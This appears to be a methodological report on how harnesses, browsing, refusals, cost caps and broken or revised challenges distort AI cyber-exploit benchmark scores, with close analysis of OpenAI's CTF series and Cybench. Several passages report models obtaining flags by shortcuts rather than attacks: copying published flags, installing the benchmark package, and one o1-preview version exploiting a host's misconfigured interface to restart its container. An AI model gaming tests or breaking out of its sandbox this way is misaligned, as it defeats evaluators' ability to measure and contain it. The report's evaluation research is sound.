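A harness can also change the score through the messages it sends the model. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known, patched browser flaws into working exploits. It has two variants, both of which allow 300 turns. In the baseline variant, the model receives no messages about its budget. In the "nudged" variant, the harness warns the model when the budget is nearly gone and encourages it to continue if it stops early.

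Encouraging messages may turn some early exits into successes, while a warning near the end gives the model time to submit what it has. The warning is useful on ExploitBench, which gives credit for 16 separate capabilities, but on a CTF challenge it helps only if the model is already close to the flag.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of the 41 flaws. This count combines the two variants, so it doesn't show how much the reminders contributed. Combining them also raises the number of trials from three to six. Even if the reminders had no effect, a model with a 20% chance of success per trial would succeed at least once 49% of the time in three trials and 74% in six.

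In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran two models on 180 NYU CTF challenges with and without a short prompt instruction. It said "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and told the model to rely only on reasoning. With the instruction, GPT-4.1's pass@3 fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.8% to 10.0%.

The combined drop is 3.9 percentage points, from 49 successes in 360 to 35. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 9 points, so chance could explain the difference. Both prompts used the same challenges, so a paired analysis might give a narrower interval. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the original score probably came from solutions the models remembered. The instruction could also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, which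 comes from training too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The clearest evidence on harness design comes from Wei and colleagues, who had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder rewrite its own workflow, the part of the harness that controls how to call the model and use its responses. The model stayed the same throughout. The model proposed new versions of the workflow, received their scores on 54 practice challenges, and tried again. On the 36 test challenges, the average number solved in one attempt was 19.8 with the original workflow, 22.8 with a version from the second iteration, and 22.6 with a version from the ninth.

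Failures caused by badly formatted output fell from 2.9 per run to zero, a drop about as large as the whole gain. The model may have had the skill to solve some of those challenges but failed them because the original harness couldn't parse its output. The breakdown doesn't prove this, because other kinds of failure also changed, including the number of challenges where the model ran out of rounds, which rose by two.

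Wei and colleagues also had the model revise the prompt after each failed attempt. Ten attempts with revised prompts left 6.7 of the 36 challenges unsolved, compared with 7.0 for ten ordinary attempts. They credit the revisions with a sharp drop in format errors, but ordinary repeated attempts produced nearly the same drop.

### Internet access

Many CTF challenges have solutions online, so a model with internet access can look up the answer instead of hacking. OpenAI tested the released version of deep research with and without browsing. It also recalculated the browsing score after removing contaminated rollouts, in which the model had found hints or solutions.

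| Tier | pass@1, browsing | pass@1, contaminated rollouts removed | pass@12, browsing | pass@12, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 92% | 82% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% | 91% | 55% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 70% | 47% |

With the contaminated rollouts removed, pass@1 with browsing was within the margin of error of pass@1 without it. OpenAI concludes that browsing raised the score mainly by exposing solutions, and may not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking.

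Contamination also narrowed the gap between the high-school and collegiate scores. At pass@12, the collegiate score was 27 points lower without browsing, but only one point lower with it. Solutions to the collegiate challenges may have been easier to find, or the model may have searched for them more often because it got stuck.

A large *k* magnifies the problem, because one successful search in twelve attempts is enough to count the challenge as solved. Suppose a model solves a challenge honestly with probability *p* and, independently, finds the answer online with probability *q*. The extra score from searching is

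$$(1-p)^k\left[1-(1-q)^k\right]$$

With *q* at 10%, a challenge that the model can't solve honestly gains 10 points at pass@1 and 72 at pass@12. If the model has an honest success rate of 5%, the gains are 9.5 and 39 points. At an honest rate of 30%, the gain is larger at pass@1 (7 points) than at pass@12 (1 point), because twelve honest attempts almost always include a success anyway. Contamination therefore inflates pass@12 most on the hard challenges, which are the ones that separate strong models from weak ones.

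The deep research results fit this pattern. On the collegiate tier, removing contaminated rollouts lowers pass@1 by 18 points, while switching off browsing lowers pass@12 by 36. On the professional tier the drops are 12 and 23 points. (The two methods of excluding online solutions differ, so the ratios are only approximate.)

Discarding contaminated rollouts can also distort the score. Suppose the model looked up the answer in four of 16 rollouts and solved the challenge without doing so in three of the others. Discarding the four gives a success rate of 3/12, or 25%, while counting them as failures gives 3/16, or 19%. The 25% is too high if the model searches mainly when it is stuck, because the discarded rollouts would then be the ones it was least likely to solve without searching. If every rollout of a challenge is contaminated, discarding them removes the challenge from the average.

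Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they added web search to D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planning model delegates work to others. The average score on the NYU CTF challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, which corresponds to a gain of 62 successes, from 68 to 130, in 540 combinations of model and challenge. In the logs, Lee and colleagues found 63 cases in which the system copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it followed a published solution. Some of those cases may concern the same challenge, but judging by these counts, copying could explain most of the gain.

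In one of these cases, the system installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed, so it didn't need a published solution. Blocking web search wouldn't prevent this if the model could still download packages. OpenAI downloaded the necessary packages in advance when it switched off browsing for deep research, and checked that every challenge was still solvable.

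Lee and colleagues also report 14.4% on the old NYU CTF challenges and 6.3% in five live competitions, where the challenges were new. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the live challenges could also have been harder.

### Refusals and safety filters

A model that refuses to attack the target scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. Refusals matter more as developers train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to decline operational help with cyber abuse, including chained exploitation. The two harder tiers of OpenAI's CTF evaluation require chaining at least two exploitation steps. OpenAI says it saw no meaningful drop in capability tests from this training.

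On a biology test, however, GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessors because it refused more of the multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. If every refusal counted as a correct answer, its score would be 83.3%. That is an upper limit, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

An evaluator can use the same method on CTF challenges, but the range of possible scores may be wide. If a model solves 50% of the challenges and refuses 20%, its score without refusals could be from 50% to 70%. Testing a version without the safety training gives a more direct answer. OpenAI did this for deep research, using a research-only model that lacked the public release's additional safety training.

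A safety filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks requests or responses and blocks those that look dangerous. The harness may then receive an error or an empty message, end the rollout and record a failure. Longer rollouts are more likely to trigger the filter. If it blocks 1% of turns at random and each block ends the rollout, 86% of rollouts get through 15 turns but only 37% get through 100. Such a filter could make a larger turn budget look useless, even if the model would have benefited from it.

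### Reasoning effort and limits on time and money

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text they write while reasoning before they act. Raising it could increase the score if the harness limits turns, but lower the score if the harness limits tokens. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens per turn at low effort and 20,000 at high effort. With a limit of 100 turns, high effort lets the model write ten times as much without losing any turns, but with a limit of one million written tokens, it leaves only 50 turns instead of 500.

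OpenAI states in the GPT-5.2 card that it used high reasoning effort on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, but doesn't specify the reasoning effort in its description of the CTF test.

A cost cap can lower the score by ending attempts that would have succeeded with more spending. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, stopped each attempt once it had cost $3 and counted it as failed. In AISI's tests with 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive just under $60. The tasks and models were different, but a $3 cap would evidently have ended many of those attempts early.

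Under a cap in dollars, a model that costs twice as much per token as another gets half as many tokens. If a developer halves its prices, each rollout can use twice as many tokens, so the score could rise even though the model, harness and cap are unchanged.

Limits on elapsed time have a similar weakness. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known software vulnerabilities, allows two hours per attempt, so a model completes fewer turns if its developer's servers are slow. Each model also ran in the harness its developer recommended, which according to Cheng and colleagues was Claude Code for Anthropic's models. A comparison between developers on this benchmark therefore compares harnesses as well as models.

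### Broken challenges

A challenge may be unsolvable because of a fault in the test. Wei and colleagues excluded ten of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges. Seven relied on servers that no longer worked, two put the flag in an image that a text-only model couldn't read, and one lacked essential files. A text-only model that solved the other 90 would score 90% on the full set and 100% after the exclusions. An evaluator who compared scores from before and after the exclusions would therefore see an improvement even if the model's ability hadn't changed.

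Such faults are fairly common. Lee and colleagues found implementation problems in 26 of the NYU CTF challenges, including missing files and local setups that didn't match the original competition. OpenAI has repaired startup problems and other bugs in fewer than 10% of its CTF challenges, and warns that these bugs may have made the earlier scores of GPT-4o and o1 too low.

Retries hide the effect of some interruptions but not others. The table shows how different problems would affect the score on a challenge that a model would normally solve in half its rollouts.

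| Problem | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | over 99.9% |
| The server fails to start in 30% of rollouts | 35% | 99.4% |
| The model refuses in half the rollouts | 25% | 97% |
| A budget cuts off the slower half of the successes | 25% | 97% |
| The model always refuses, or an essential file is missing | 0% | 0% |

Making many attempts almost eliminates the effect of random faults on the score for a challenge of this difficulty, but doesn't reduce the effect of permanent ones. Comparing pass@1 and pass@12 won't reveal a permanent fault, because the scores look the same as they would if the challenge were too hard for the model. Running a known solution would show whether the challenge still works.

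A broken challenge can even produce a false success. In one rollout that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server for a Cybench web challenge, so it found the published solution in the organisers' public code repository and copied the flag. A flag checker would mark this as solved, although the model never attacked anything. Without internet access, the model would have failed the same broken challenge.

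### What a correct flag can hide

Milner and colleagues studied how often models obtain flags without carrying out an attack. They used the D-CIPHER harness to run six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF and two other collections. The models recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts.

A program divided each transcript into steps and found where the flag first appeared. Language models then judged whether the tested model had attacked the target before that point. Human reviewers examined the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

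| How the model obtained the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers verified | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the flags in the last row were exposed, for instance in a file the model could read. Milner and colleagues count 151 such cases and only 17 in which the model remembered the flag or looked it up. Evaluators would therefore have to repair the challenges, because removing published solutions from a model's training data or blocking the internet would not fix most cases.

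The 16.2% shouldn't be read as a rate of cheating, because the author of an easy challenge may have intended solvers to find an exposed flag. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut in such cases. The classification also contains some errors. When security researchers checked a sample of 92 attempts, they agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that the transcript showed no attack.

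Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31%. The median model recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench attempts, which is surprisingly low given that other evaluators' strongest models have saturated the benchmark. The $3 cap, the harness and unreachable servers may all have contributed, but the study didn't vary them, so it can't show how much each mattered.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an actual attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. Although the reductions were similar, some models were close enough to change order. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change in order, and about zero on the HackTheBox challenges. With only six models, a few changes among near-ties can produce correlations this low, so they are better evidence that small leads are unreliable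 than that the original ranking was wrong.

Evaluators can't find the unsupported flags just by searching for suspicious commands. A keyword filter that Milner and colleagues tried caught 29.0% of them, but it also caught 28.2% of the flags that followed an attack. The same command can be part of a careful analysis in one rollout and reveal an exposed flag in another.

ExploitGym counts an attempt as a success only if it captures the correct flag and a language model judges that it used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. The older Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36, 15 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview's score is therefore about six times that of Opus 4.6 if every flag counts, and more than ten times if only those captured through the intended flaw count.

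## Which comparisons in OpenAI's series of CTF scores hold?

OpenAI has published CTF scores for its models since 2024. Scores on professional challenges range from 1% for GPT-4o to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Over that period, OpenAI changed the number of attempts, the turn limit, the challenges and the tiers it reports. A dash in the table marks a detail that OpenAI doesn't state next to the score.

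| Date | Model | n | k | Turn limit | Challenges | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 10 | 30 | 172 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview (near-final) | – | 12 | 60 | over 100 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | – | 12 | 60 | over 100 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Dec 2024 | o1-preview, rescored | – | 12 | 60 | over 100 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
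| Dec 2024 | o1 | – | 12 | 60 | over 100 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini | – | 12 | 60 | over 100, some repaired | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Feb 2025 | Deep research, no browsing | 16 | 12 | – | over 100, some repaired | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 16 | 12 | – | over 100 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | 16 | 12 | – | over 100 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 16 | 12 | – | over 100 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
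| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | – | – | – | revised set | – | – | 27% (tier not named) |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 16 | 12 | – | revised set | not reported | not reported | 76% |

The tools changed least, and nearly all of OpenAI's descriptions mention the same kind of Linux machine.

Several settings changed between the first two rows. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The September 2024 *o1 system card*, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini, describes 12 attempts, 60 rounds and a different set of challenges with an added "miscellaneous" category.

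The two extra attempts can't have mattered much. If *p* is the chance of solving a challenge in one attempt, they raise the chance of solving it by (1 − *p*)^10 − (1 − *p*)^12, which is at most 6.7 percentage points. The effect of the extra rounds is harder to judge. GPT-4o sometimes filled its context window by printing large files, so more rounds wouldn't always have helped. The effect of changing the challenges has no known upper limit, so the eight-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on high-school challenges could come entirely from differences in the setup.

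### Two sets of scores for o1-preview

OpenAI published scores for o1-preview in September 2024 and again three months later, when it released o1.

| Model and card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, near-final version (September) | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version (September) | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, rescored (December) | 50% | 25% | 16% |
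| o1 (December) | 46% | 13% | 13% |

In the December card, OpenAI writes that the results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of an "updated evaluation methodology". It doesn't describe the update or say which version of o1-preview it rescored. The scores rose by 7, 25 and 9 points if it was the final version, or by 23, 25 and 14 if it was the near-final one. In either case, the collegiate score rose from zero to a quarter of the challenges, which is more than a slight difference.

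In both cards, OpenAI states the same number of attempts (12) and rounds (60), the same tools and the same rules for selecting challenges. A reader who checked all of these would have concluded that the scores were comparable.

Chance probably doesn't explain the rise unless the collegiate tier was very small. If it had 24 challenges, the 25% corresponds to six that o1-preview failed in September and solved in December. Six changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 16 challenges there would be only four changes, and chance could reasonably explain the result for that tier alone, but scores on the other two tiers rose as well.

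Whether o1 appears to improve on o1-preview depends on which o1-preview score is the baseline. On professional challenges, o1's 13% is five times the near-final o1-preview's score and almost twice the final version's, but it is lower than o1-preview's rescored 16%. Only the last comparison uses a single method for both models, and it shows no improvement. The baseline also matters in the September card, where o1-mini narrowly beats the near-final o1-preview on high-school and professional challenges but loses clearly to the final version on both.

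The decimals in the September scores also suggest that OpenAI was probably already running more than 12 rollouts per challenge. If each challenge counted as simply solved or unsolved, 2.5% and 3.9% would both have to correspond to whole numbers of challenges in the professional tier. That is impossible for a tier of 200 challenges or fewer, and OpenAI describes the full set as "over a hundred". Some challenges must therefore have received fractional scores, which the unbiased estimator produces when an evaluator runs more than *k* rollouts, with *k* being 12 here.

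In September, both models scored higher on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. OpenAI attributes this to the professional tier's much larger size and more diverse tasks. A larger tier makes a score of exactly zero less likely, but it doesn't raise the expected percentage. For example, a model that solves 2.5% of challenges on average would score zero on a tier of 20 about 60% of the time.

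OpenAI adds that most of the solutions used shortcuts the organisers hadn't foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. When scores are this low, closing a few shortcuts could eliminate most of the solutions.

Repairs to the test can also remove successes, so an updated setup doesn't necessarily give higher scores. In one attempt, a research version of o1-preview without the final safety training couldn't reach its target because the target's container had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag. Fixing the misconfiguration would have made this workaround impossible, though the model wouldn't have needed it if the startup bug had been fixed.

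### Earlier models' scores in later cards

Rescoring an old model takes time and money, and OpenAI often copies the old scores into the new model's system card instead. The *o3-mini system card* describes the copied scores of o1 and earlier models as "for reference only" because they came from slightly older versions of the dataset. OpenAI had since repaired fewer than 10% of the challenges.

This casts doubt on part of o3-mini's lead over o1. If the repairs were spread evenly over the tiers and o1 would have solved every repaired challenge, o1's scores could have risen by up to 10 points. That could explain o3-mini's 8-point lead on each of the two upper tiers, but not all of its 15-point lead on high-school challenges.

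OpenAI says the repairs first affected o3-mini's results, so they don't explain the rescoring of o1-preview. The dataset and the method therefore changed at different times, and only o3-mini and later models were tested after both changes.

OpenAI compares deep research with o1 in the same way, writing that deep research scored "nearly 3x higher" on collegiate challenges, even without browsing. But 55% is 4.2 times o1's published 13%. A ratio just under three would require an o1 score of about 19%. OpenAI may have meant o3-mini, whose 21% gives a ratio of 2.6, or it may have had an unpublished o1 result. The second explanation fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that o1's scores came from an earlier card.

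A ratio with such a small denominator is unstable anyway. If the tier had 24 challenges, o1's 13% would be three of them. One more success for o1 would have lowered the ratio to 3.3, and one fewer would have raised it to 6.6.

The direction of the comparison is much more certain than the ratio. The repairs could close the 42-point gap only if they affected at least 42% of the collegiate tier. They affected fewer than 10% of all challenges, which is at most 11 in a set of 120. Eleven repairs could close the gap only if the tier had 26 or fewer challenges, all the repairs were in that tier, and o1 would have solved every repaired challenge. Deep research also beat o3-mini, which OpenAI had tested after the repairs, by 34 points on collegiate challenges and 26 on professional ones.

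The turn limits may still differ. OpenAI specifies 60 rounds for o3-mini but doesn't say what limit, if any, it set for deep research. If deep research was allowed more rounds, part of its lead could come from longer rollouts.

OpenAI also manually adjusted the settings and tools for the research-only version of deep research to improve its performance without browsing. It made no such change for the browsing version or for other models. If the research-only version scored higher, its lead would reflect better elicitation as well as any difference in the models. The 82%, 55% and 47% in the table are the released version's scores.

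### Comparisons within early 2025

The comparison between o3 and o4-mini avoids most of these problems. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, both models attempted the same challenges, with 16 rollouts per challenge and no browsing. The larger model, o3, led by 9, 13 and 18 points on the three tiers. If the set had 99 challenges, split equally among the tiers, the average lead would be 13 points, with an unpaired 95% interval of about 1 to 26. A paired analysis would probably narrow that interval.

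OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* describes the CTF test in almost the same words used for deep research that month. Both models had 16 rollouts per challenge, and OpenAI reported pass@12. GPT-4.5 scored 2% on professional challenges, compared with 47% for deep research without browsing. This is one of the largest gaps in the series, and no stated change in the test accounts for it. A large difference is plausible because OpenAI trained deep research to reason at length, while GPT-4.5 was a more conventional model.

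o3's lead over deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, is harder to interpret. The test descriptions match, but the lead averages only about 11 points across the tiers, with an interval of about −2 to 23 under the same assumptions as before. Deep research was also optimised for browsing, so testing it without browsing may have disadvantaged it.

OpenAI attributes the gains of o3 and o4-mini over earlier o-series models to better tool use and the ability to use long rollouts. Because OpenAI no longer reports a turn limit, readers can't tell whether the new models used the previous 60 rounds better or were allowed more.

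### Why GPT-5 scored 27% after o3's 59%

Four months after o3 scored 59% on professional challenges, GPT-5 scored 27%, but on a different set of challenges. OpenAI had revised its CTF set in July 2025, between the two releases. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI says it added more recent challenges, rebalanced the types of challenge across difficulty levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or didn't test anything meaningful.

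Removing easy challenges lowers a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 challenges, or 60%. If the evaluator removes 15 of the solved challenges, the score falls to 9 of 25, or 36%. If the evaluator then adds 12 recent challenges and the model solves one of them, the score falls to 10 of 37, or 27%.

The recent challenges may also have lowered scores by reducing contamination, since their solutions may have been published too late to be in the models' training data.

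The published scores don't establish whether GPT-5 was better than o3 at these challenges. The revised set could account for the whole drop in score, but the scores are also consistent with GPT-5 being slightly worse or much better. To compare the models, OpenAI would need scores for both on the same set.

OpenAI may already have run o3 on the revised challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) ranks o3 first on collegiate challenges, ahead of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. That ranking makes sense only if both models faced the same challenges. If those were the revised ones, comparing o3's score on the revised professional challenges with its old 59% would show how much harder the new set was.

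The revision also affects risk decisions, because OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Deep research with browsing scored 70% on the old professional challenges, which was below the High threshold even though the score included attempts in which the model had found solutions online. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on the revised set and was also below the threshold. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold in either card. If the threshold stayed at the same percentage when the challenges became harder, a model would have needed more skill to reach it.

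### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) presents the rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, published the same day, repeats both figures and links the rise to models' ability to work for longer without human help.

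Both scores come from after the July revision. In the November card, OpenAI lists its recent changes to the cyber tests and mentions no further change to the CTF challenges, so the two models were probably tested on the same set.

The tier is less certain, because OpenAI doesn't name one when it quotes the two figures. By November, though, it was reporting results only for professional challenges. If the 27% came from a mix of tiers, the comparison would understate the rise, because the professional challenges are supposed to be the hardest.

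The rise is too large to be noise. With 40 challenges, the unpaired 95% interval for a 49-point gain would be about 30 to 68 points. Even with 20 challenges, the lower end would be above 20 points.

The cause of the gain is less clear. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used compaction, which OpenAI says improves completion rates on CTF challenges. OpenAI also writes that the model "performed significantly better than previous models" because it could work across several context windows. By OpenAI's account, then, much of the gain came from longer rollouts.

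The 76% is a reasonable measure of what the complete system can do, because an attacker who gains access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also benefits from compaction. It is a poorer measure of how much the model itself improved between August and November. GPT-5 might have scored well above 27% with compaction, or it might have written poor summaries and gained little. Running GPT-5 with compaction would help to separate the effect of compaction from the model's own improvement.

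If both scores are pass@12, they also don't show how much single attempts improved. If every challenge were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have risen from 2.6% to 11.2%. If each model solved some challenges every time and the rest never, it would have risen from 27% to 76%. The true rates are presumably somewhere in between.

OpenAI expects future models to "continue on this trajectory". That is a sensible assumption for planning safeguards, but two scores are weak evidence for a trend, especially if compaction, a new way of managing memory, produced much of the rise. Compaction can remove the limit of a single context window only once. The score also can't rise another 49 points, because that would take it past 100%.

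### Scores on newer challenge sets

The next large jump came with another new set of challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the harder set of 63 challenges, about 21 points above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76%, but the difference has no clear meaning because the two models faced different challenges.

The direction of the difference is easier to defend than its size. If the new set is harder, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have scored less than 76% on it, and the gap would be larger than 21 points. This assumes that Sol did not get more attempts or a much larger budget. The same reasoning suggests that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was better than o3, because it scored 17 points higher on a set from which OpenAI had removed trivial tasks. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 was better than o3, because GPT-5 scored lower on a test that was probably harder.

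Sol's 96.7% also can't be a simple count of solved challenges, since the closest possible score, 61 of 63, is 96.8%. Some challenges must have received fractional scores, as they would under pass@1 or the unbiased pass@12 estimator. A pass@1 of 96.7% would be a much stronger result than a pass@12 of 96.7%, so any comparison with the earlier scores has to use the same *k*.

Sandbox Bench allows a more direct comparison, because GPT-6 Astra and Sol attempted the same 22 targets. Astra captured ten flags and Sol captured one. Even if Sol's flag was one that Astra missed, a ten-to-one split would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Astra's lead is therefore strong evidence of improvement, as long as the models had the same budgets and number of attempts.

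### Cyber Range scenarios with no result

OpenAI's Cyber Range had two scenarios in April 2025 and five by August. In November, OpenAI added four more and began marking each scenario PASS or FAIL based on 16 trials. By the time of GPT-5.4, the range had 15 scenarios. An overall pass rate therefore depends on which scenarios existed when OpenAI tested the model.

In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.2 passes 7 of the 15 scenarios, or 47%, if the four with no result for it are counted as failures. OpenAI presumably didn't run the model on those four. GPT-5.2 passed 7 of the 11 scenarios that have a result, or 64%.

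GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 scenarios, or 73%, which puts it 26 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on overall rates. But GPT-5.2 would also have reached 73% if it had passed all four missing scenarios. Its 64% isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 73% either, because it covers only 11 of the 15 scenarios.

A fair comparison would use only the 11 scenarios with results for both models. GPT-5.4 failed four scenarios overall. If all four are among the 11, both models passed seven of the 11 and are tied. If all four are among the scenarios with no result for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 passed all 11 and leads by 36 percentage points. Distinguishing between these cases requires the results for each scenario.

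Models other than GPT-5.2 have missing results too. In the November table, a scenario called Taint Shared Content has a dash for all four models. This doesn't bias a comparison between those four, because they all lack the same result, but it would affect a comparison with a later model that has a result for that scenario.

Some Cyber Range results remain comparable even though the scoring rule changed. In April 2025, OpenAI ran 16 unaided trials of o3 on a simple privilege-escalation scenario, in which the model has to gain higher access rights on a second machine, and reported a pass@12 of zero. That score means every trial failed, so o3 would also have received a FAIL under the later rule. In the November table, GPT-5 fails the scenario with the same name, while GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max pass. If the scenario itself didn't change, o3 can be added to that comparison without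 being rerun.

### Sound, doubtful and unsupported comparisons

In the table below, a comparison is sound if the models appear to have taken the same test and the conclusion doesn't depend on a small gap. It is doubtful if the direction of the difference is plausible but something other than the model could explain much of it. It is unsupported if the published scores can't establish the claim or if OpenAI's figures contradict it.

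| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| o3 beats o4-mini | Sound | They had the same rollouts and challenges, and o3 leads on every tier |
| Deep research without browsing beats GPT-4.5 | Sound | OpenAI describes the same procedure, and the professional gap is 45 points |
| o1 shows no gain over o1-preview on CTF challenges | Sound | OpenAI scored both with its updated method in December 2024 |
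| GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on Sandbox Bench | Sound, if budgets and attempts matched | They had the same 22 targets, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Deep research beats o1 on collegiate challenges | Sound on direction, doubtful on size | The gap is larger than the repairs could plausibly explain, but the turn limit may have changed |
| o3-mini beats o1 on collegiate and professional challenges | Doubtful | Repaired challenges could account for the 8-point leads |
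| The model itself improved by 49 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Doubtful | The set was probably the same, but compaction accounts for an unknown part of the rise |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beats o3 | Doubtful | The newer model scored higher on a probably harder set, but it also had compaction |
| GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.2 on the Cyber Range by 26 points | Unsupported | Four scenarios have no result for GPT-5.2 |
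| Deep research scores "nearly 3x" o1 on collegiate challenges | Unsupported | The published scores give a ratio of 4.2 and come from different versions of the test |
| o1 improved on o1-preview's September scores | Unsupported | The apparent gain disappears when both models have scores from the same method |
| GPT-5 is worse than o3 | Unsupported | OpenAI replaced part of the challenge set between the two tests |
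| Professional scores rose by 75 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Unsupported as a measurement | The challenges, attempts, method and memory management all changed along the way |

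## Can Cybench scores from different evaluators be compared?

Anyone can run Cybench, unlike OpenAI's private CTF challenges, and several groups have published scores on it. Small differences between their scores mean little, because evaluators have used from 33 to all 40 of the challenges, allowed from one to 30 attempts, and set different budgets. Claude Opus 4.5's published score differs by ten points between two Anthropic reports.

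### The original test

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each of the 40 challenges. Besides the 15-step limit, they allowed 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output per step. Even this original test didn't set the same limits for every model. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty response under the 2,000-token output limit, so they raised its limit to 32,768.

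These attempts were unguided. In the guided mode, the model answers a series of intermediate questions for each challenge, the last of which asks for the flag. It gets five steps and one answer per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured 17.5% of the flags without guidance and 15.0% with it, and it answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. A reader who sees only "43.9% on Cybench" could easily mistake it for the share of challenges solved.

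Zhang and colleagues also ran the two strongest models in four harness designs, with three attempts per challenge. The table shows how many of the 40 challenges each model solved at least once without guidance.

| Harness design | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structured: the model writes a reflection, a plan, its reasoning and a log before each command | 7 | 7 |
| Action only: the model writes just the command | 6 | 5 |
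| Pseudoterminal: the model types into a simulated terminal that keeps its state | 8 | 4 |
| Structured, with web search | 8 | 6 |

The models tie in the structured design, but Claude solves twice as many challenges as GPT-4o in the pseudoterminal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra options help models that use them well and hinder those that don't. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The largest is GPT-4o's drop from seven challenges to four. Even if it lost three challenges and gained none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four.

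### How later evaluators ran it

Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which compares AI agents on public benchmarks, uses all 40 Cybench challenges and ran most models once. Anthropic left out one challenge when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, three in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and five for Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

Alias Robotics, a security company, used 33 of Cybench's 40 challenges for the results in *CT0* (2026). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studied the cost of security agents using a 39-challenge version from the UK institute's Inspect library, a public collection of AI tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, covers all 40.

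In the table, a dash marks a detail that the evaluator doesn't give with the score.

| Test | Challenges | k | n | Budget | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, main test | 40 | 1 | 1 | 15 steps | Structured design, Kali Linux |
| Original, harness comparison | 40 | 3 | 3 | 15 steps | Four designs |
| HAL | 40 | 1 | 1 (2 for two models) | – | – |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 39 | 1 | 30 | – | Code editor and terminal, Kali Linux |
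| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 37 | 1 and 30 | 30 | – | Code editor and terminal, Kali Linux |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 35 | 1 | 10 | – | Includes a "think" tool, with the model's usual thinking mode off |
| Alias Robotics | 33 | 3 | 3 | 300 interactions, 245 minutes and $40 | – |
| Inspect version | 39 | 1 | 3 | Three flag submissions | Bash and Python tools |
| Code World Model | 40 | 10 | – | – | – |

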